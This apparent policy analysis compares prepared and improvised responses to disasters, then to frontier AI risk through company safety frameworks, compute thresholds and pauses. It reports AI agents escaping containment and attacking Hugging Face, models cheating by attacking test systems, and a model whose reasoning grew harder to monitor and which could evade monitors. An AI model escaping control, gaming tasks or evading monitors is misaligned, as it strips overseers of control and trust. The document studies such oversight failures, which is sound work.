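When preparedness spending over two presidential terms was 1 percent higher, damage in the next term was about 0.105 percent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49 million, or about $7.37 per dollar, within one term. Flood defences outlast a presidency, and including later savings raises the figure to about $15, assuming 4 percent interest and defences that lose 6 percent of their value each year.

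The margin of error on the first figure is wide, with possible savings from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. The figure is also an average, so the next project would save less if the government had already built the most useful ones. Money meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as grants for training and contingency planning, had no clear effect on damage, so the savings seem to have come from prevention. Training may still have saved lives, which the damage figures leave out, but the evidence supports prevention projects such as levees more strongly than emergency planning.

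Voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief, but not measurably for spending on preparedness. Over five elections, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in counties where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes this view of voters and argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. Both findings could be true if people approve of preparedness when asked but don't notice it when they vote. Testing frontier models has the same political disadvantage as building a levee, because nobody receives a payment when a disaster is prevented.

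### Pandemics

In October 2019, weeks before Covid-19 appeared, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also scored their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and how much people trust it. The United States came first, with 83.5.

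The first studies suggested that preparation had been useless or even harmful. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that by July 2020 countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relationship. After adjusting for other differences between countries, the study found that the score did not predict deaths, but each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests of the index had similarly discouraging results.

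These studies had three problems. First, countries that prepare well also tend to count deaths well, while some with weak systems recorded only one or two in every hundred Covid deaths. Second, well-prepared countries tend to be rich and have older populations, and the virus was more likely to kill older people. Third, the studies were done too early in the pandemic. In the larger EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

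Later researchers corrected the official death counts or used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They also adjusted for age. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how each step changed the results, measured 300 days after a country's first case. A 10 percent higher preparedness score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths, but with 7 percent fewer deaths once missing deaths were counted, and 10 percent fewer once age was also taken into account. Only the last result was distinguishable from no effect, and it was close to the threshold.

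Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) studied 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means a country did twice as badly as the United States, given the ages of its people. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, so age, more than the counting of deaths, had reversed the sign. After they also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

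That result depends on one set of death estimates. Many countries don't register all deaths, so researchers model them. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, according to the GHS Index website.

*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes their 2025 study, which adjusted for income and corruption and separated islands from other countries. Among non-island countries, higher scores on the index still predicted fewer deaths. A country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. The score made no difference on islands, which averaged far fewer deaths than other countries (59 per 100,000 against 193). Many islands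 had closed their borders, which some could do even with poor hospitals and hardly any plan.

### Having a plan and using it

The index also scored plans separately from the ability to carry them out. The table gives Ledesma and colleagues' results for five of the index's measures. Negative numbers mean fewer deaths.

| Measure | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths | Change in the death ratio for 5 more points, allowing for income (range) |
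|---|---|---|
| Having a national health emergency plan | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |

Only the last two results are clearly different from zero. The estimate for exercises is larger than the one for plans, so exercises may well help, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

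The United States had planned and rehearsed for a pandemic before Covid-19. The Obama administration left its successor a pandemic playbook, and in 2019 federal and state officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which exposed confusion about who was in charge. When Covid-19 arrived, early rules delayed testing and states adopted different policies. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States had only the 41st lowest death ratio. Britain's plan was for influenza, and its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

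Well-governed countries may simply be more likely both to prepare and to cope. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all of them, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship mostly faded when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, which suggests that the index had largely been measuring the difference between the two groups. The separate groups are small, so the study could have missed a real but modest benefit. Detection and the risk environment were the only parts of the index with a clear link to mortality in 2021.

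### Laws written after financial crashes

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the following June the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later, with no votes against it in the Senate. The Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, required independent audit committees, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, and banned most company loans to executives.

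In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano compared these four rules with the existing research and concluded that most of it gave little reason to expect them to work. Congress had hardly discussed this research, because share prices were falling and an election was close. Reformers had already been recommending the rules for years. Romano wanted to make them optional, and later proposed that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire unless Congress renews them.

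John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that such laws can pass only during a crisis. Banks and large companies are always organised, while ordinary investors pay attention only after they have lost money. Once their attention fades, the industry persuades legislators and regulators to weaken the rules. Coffee calls this rise and fall in strictness the "regulatory sine curve". If he is right, an expiry date would mostly help the industry.

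Later events partly support him. Regulators repeatedly postponed one of the Act's most expensive requirements, an outside audit of financial controls, for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them. In 2018 Congress also relaxed the rules it had made after the 2008 crash for banks with assets between $50 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own weaker rules and supervision.

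But in a 2014 review of more than 120 papers, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found that Sarbanes-Oxley had survived almost intact. Its costs had fallen and companies' financial reports seemed to have improved, though the research could not establish that the Act was the reason or that its benefits exceeded its costs. The Act has done better than Romano's criticism would suggest and lasted better than Coffee's curve would suggest. Neither Romano nor Coffee could compare it with a similar law written calmly in advance, because Congress has passed so few.

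### Germany's nuclear reversal

In 2002 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three days later Merkel suspended the extension. Operators shut the oldest reactors within days. At the end of June, parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short reprieve during the energy crisis.

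Germany's reactors were the same as before the accident, and that May a government safety commission reported that they were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. But the political situation had changed, and in late March Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from an estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to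 between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They argue that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident could consider the closures worth this.

The estimate depends largely on the value placed on a human life, and on small increases in pollution multiplied across millions of people. It also assumes that the closures did not affect the growth of wind and solar power. If they led Germany to build these faster, the true cost was lower than estimated.

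The choice of comparison matters more. The figures compare the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running, but under the 2002 law most of them would have closed by the early 2020s anyway. A large part of the cost therefore came from a policy that Germany had adopted calmly, nine years before Fukushima. The 2011 decision was reactive, but it mostly restored that older plan. The cost of the reversals themselves is easier to see, because in 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension.

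### Which disasters led to treaties?

International agreements after disasters have depended heavily on what governments had ready.

| Event | What was ready | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its voluntary standards | More voluntary reviews, no treaty |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Years of UN talks and the prospect of substitute chemicals | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
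| Chernobyl explosion, Soviet Union, 1986 | IAEA guidelines on warning neighbours and helping them | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima meltdowns, Japan, 2011 | The IAEA and the Chernobyl conventions | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization and its regulations | A binding agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Five conditions seem to favour a treaty: an existing international body with experts whom rival governments trust, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments whose interests roughly agree, and a solution ready to adopt. Chernobyl met all five. Its fallout set off alarms at a Swedish power plant, its source was clear, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA. The agency had published guidelines on notification and assistance in the two years before the explosion, so diplomats already had a text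 to work from. Chatham House's researchers recommend the same kind of preparation for AI.

Covid-19 harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed. Governments still disputed where the virus had come from, and rich countries bought vaccines for themselves first. Negotiators postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs.

The response to one accident can also help with the response to the next. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

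The five conditions come from a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known, so they may fit those cases better than they predict new ones. Governments also don't always need a disaster to act, since they agreed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 before anything had gone badly wrong in either place.

### Iraq and the plans that were lying around

Having a proposal ready does not make it a good one. The post *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a warning. From the late 1990s, a group of Republicans around a think tank called the Project for the New American Century wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy, and at first his advisers disagreed about what that policy should be. The attacks of September 11 followed.

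Iraq had not carried out the attacks, and most of the hijackers were Saudi. But the attacks seemed to confirm the group's general view that hostile states and terrorists threatened America and that America should use its power against them. The group's members included the vice president and the defence secretary, and they were now trying to persuade a frightened president and public. The public did not demand an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. Iraq turned out to have no active programme for weapons of mass destruction, and the occupation went badly.

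Buck concludes that an AI disaster could similarly give power to a group whose proposals have little to do with what happened. For example, if a criminal used AI to kill many people, the government might turn to those who mainly fear that AI will escape human control, and they might choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly. This goes further than Kingdon's account of ready solutions waiting for a problem, because here the solution barely addressed the problem.

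A good plan may still go unused. In 2002 the State Department began planning with Iraqi exiles for the period after Saddam Hussein, but the Pentagon, which ran the occupation, made little use of the work.

Buck says he is not an expert on the Iraq War, and its causes remain disputed. One commenter on *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* thinks he neglects oil, and cites a former Treasury secretary's claim that officials had planned an invasion before September 11. If so, the attacks did more to give the administration an opportunity than to change who had influence. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*, a discussion among scholars twenty years after the invasion, lists the reason for it among the unanswered questions. The war is also a single case, but Romano's account of Sarbanes-Oxley describes much the same pattern in corporate governance, where reformers' old proposals became law because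 they were available.

### What carries over to AI?

The disaster figures apply best to AI harms that happen often. Researchers could estimate the value of flood defences because thousands of counties had suffered many floods. If AI agents keep breaking into companies' systems, governments will be able to compare security measures in a similar way. A loss of control over a very capable model might happen only once, and researchers can't calculate an average from a single event.

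Engineers also know roughly what a flood does, so they can decide how high to build a levee. Britain's mistake over influenza shows how easily a plan can miss even a fairly familiar kind of danger, and the harm from a future model is much less familiar. This favours building general abilities over planning for detailed scenarios. The Covid evidence gives some support to detection, whose nearest equivalent in AI is testing models and reporting incidents. It gives less support to written plans, and the American disaster records show no clear benefit from contingency planning.

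These studies also didn't have to deal with people adapting to the preparations. Hurricanes don't respond to sea walls, but companies can design a model to stay just below a legal threshold, and hackers look for whatever the defenders have missed. Preparation for AI could therefore lose its value faster than the 6 percent a year that Healy and Malhotra assumed for flood defences. Their estimate leaves some room for this, because a dollar spent on preparing for AI would still save more than it cost if it prevented only a fifth as much damage as a dollar spent on preparing for floods. But nobody has evidence that it would do even that well.

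Comparisons between countries will be hard to interpret for the same reason as the Covid studies. Suppose that countries with well-funded safety institutes suffer less harm from AI over the next decade. The institutes may have reduced the harm, or capable governments may have founded them and also reduced harm in other ways, by protecting their power grids, hiring better investigators and keeping the public's trust. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that are alike in these other respects, but only a few countries have a large institute, and those institutes all test models from the same few companies.

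## How have planned and improvised responses to AI compared so far?

The most detailed plans for dangerous AI models come from the companies that build them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published if-then commitments in 2023. Each company has since had a model that reached one of the triggers in its commitments, or came close enough that the company couldn't rule out that it had.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

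Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that got stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

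One part of the plan worked much as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the third level of safeguards. These included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them.

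But Anthropic had loosened the third level about a week earlier. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft. This may be right, but a standard doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can change it a week before having to meet it.

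Anthropic never had to carry out the pledge to pause, and removed it in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
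- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had called its own highest standard for guarding model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's current policy also says that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. It may also pause in other circumstances, but has not promised to.

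The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but the pledge to pause mattered most in a close race, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company giving "heightened competition" as a reason for dropping it. Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this, since a promise to pause is little burden until a company has to keep it.

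### OpenAI's "Critical" level

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept a stricter level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

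OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Some critics think OpenAI passed this point in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who read the definition this way. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, admitted that the wording was open to dispute because the flaws used in the attack may not have covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions, but in August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the lower level, High.

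The company did apply the Critical level to its next model, Astra:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, but let other work continue.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.
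- On 28 August it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers.

OpenAI therefore slowed development and stopped parts of it, but did not halt it entirely. In its defence, the framework required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI announced new ones on the day it announced the risk. OpenAI also did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. But a company can end this kind of halt by writing a standard and declaring that the standard has been met. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, so the update it had expected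 to make beforehand came late.

OpenAI argued that models like Astra can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and that its new safeguards were strong enough. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

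### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025. Mistral, IBM and Samsung were among those that had not. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

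The count is also a poor measure of the frameworks' quality. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to models not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. The commitments had no penalty for missing the deadline or for changing a framework afterwards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general pledge to pause.

### How well did compute thresholds work?

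President Biden's order set its reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 operations. No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have crossed it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order also covered planned training, so the government may have received useful reports about models still in development, but it did not publish any.

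The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 covered many more models. Epoch AI had identified over 30 above it by June 2025, including GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The threshold also covered Mistral Large 2, from one of the young European companies whose governments had opposed binding duties.

The threshold missed DeepSeek's R1. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token of text (a word or part of one). The model underlying R1 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

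6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of Biden's. The further training that turned this model into R1 was probably too small to push it over either threshold.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using an eighth as much computation two years later. Reasoning models make training computation an even weaker measure of ability. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model.

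Meanwhile, the largest companies keep training models with more computing power, so a fixed threshold also covers more models each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but exempt capable models that need less computing power to train.

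The EU partly planned for this. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, apply the stricter duties to a model below it, or exempt a developer that shows its model is not especially risky. California's SB 53 also counts the computing power used in later rounds of training. Neither law counts the computing power a model uses to answer users.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for shared limits based partly on a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI would combine it with other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore share one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. Outsiders also can't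 check the figures OpenAI has published.

### Pauses that no trigger had specified

OpenAI mostly improvised its response to the July attack. It first stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored these activities one by one. It also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every kind of training and use. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

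OpenAI later replayed the records of the attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

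On 20 September, a configuration error gave another model in training limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and an employee began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Detection had improved since July, but the barriers meant to keep models off the internet had failed again.

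OpenAI has since turned some of these emergency measures into standing rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or public release, and trained frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards.

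Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

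Improvisation seems to have worked better than the written triggers in these cases, mainly because it addressed what had gone wrong. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do, but the urgent problem in July was that the company had failed to contain its agents. The critics Nolan quotes would say that the plan did cover the attack and that OpenAI chose not to apply it. If they are right, OpenAI was avoiding its plan in July as much as improving on it.

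Anthropic slowed down even without its old pledge, which could suggest that the pledge was unnecessary, but the company chose when to do this and for how long. All these pauses lasted weeks, so they can't show whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued. OpenAI already complains that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories were applying similar standards.

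Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and include too little about working with others when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans for emergencies. Companies might also put up money that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would make promises more expensive to break, but someone would still have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and both Anthropic and OpenAI ran into trouble at that step.

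### The cases side by side

| Case | Prepared in advance? | Time from event to action | What was done | Did it last? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's third safety level, 2025** | Yes | Ready when the model came out | Screening and tighter security | Still in use | Effect on misuse not measured |
| **Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023** | Yes | Never applied | Nothing | Removed after 29 months | None to measure |
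| **OpenAI's Critical level, 2026** | Trigger yes, safeguards no | About a day | Partial pause, new safeguards | Release after 27 days, safeguards kept | More refusals in company tests |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Yes | No event, nine-month deadline | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks | Partly, since companies can revise them | Not measured |
| **Biden's compute threshold, 2023** | Yes | No event | Reports to government | Less than 15 months | Not measured |
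| **EU compute threshold, 2024** | Yes | No event | Duties on the largest models | In force | Not measured |
| **US safety institute after Mythos, 2026** | Staff and tests yes, agreements partly | About a month | More companies promised early access | Still in place | Not measured |
| **Italy's ChatGPT order, 2023** | Legal power only | 11 days after a data leak | Stopped use of Italians' data | Four weeks, but privacy changes stayed | Mixed for programmers, not measured for privacy |
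| **US directive on Anthropic, 2026** | Legal powers only | Three days after release | Licence requirement | 18 days | Anthropic's new filter blocked one attack in its own tests |
| **OpenAI's response to the July attack, 2026** | Mostly no | Immediate, once it knew | Two-week training pause, wider monitoring | Monitoring stayed | Much earlier alert in a replay |
| **OpenAI's September pause, 2026** | Monitoring yes, pause no | Staff reviewed the alert within 18 minutes | 11-day pause | Ended, but new training rules followed | Faster detection than in July |
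| **Anthropic's training delay, 2026** | No | No event | Delay of at least six weeks | Under way in December | Not measured |

Planned responses were not clearly faster than improvised ones. The US government restricted Anthropic's models within three days of their release, without a prior plan. Planning also did not reliably make measures last, since Biden's threshold and Anthropic's pledge both disappeared. The measures that lasted were often practical tools, such as classifiers, monitoring and testing staff, which people could reuse for the next problem. But a short pause isn't necessarily a failure, because a pause is supposed to end once the problem is fixed.

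Nobody has measured the effect of any of the twelve cases on serious harm. The best figures come from companies testing their own safeguards. If nobody uses OpenAI's Astra for a major attack, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody capable of such an attack tried. There is no release of the same model without safeguards to compare it with.

The results of planned and improvised responses are also hard to compare fairly because the two start from different situations. Governments and companies usually improvise after something has gone wrong, while a plan may apply before any harm occurs. Many cases also combine the two. In September, for example, OpenAI improvised a pause after an alert from monitoring it had already installed.

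The companies also wrote most of the private plans, judged whether they had followed them, and chose what to publish. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so California can challenge those that don't. But both companies keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that applies parts of its voluntary framework to California and EU law, so a promise in the voluntary framework may not be legally binding.

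Outsiders are beginning to check more of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI has also given four independent evaluators access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
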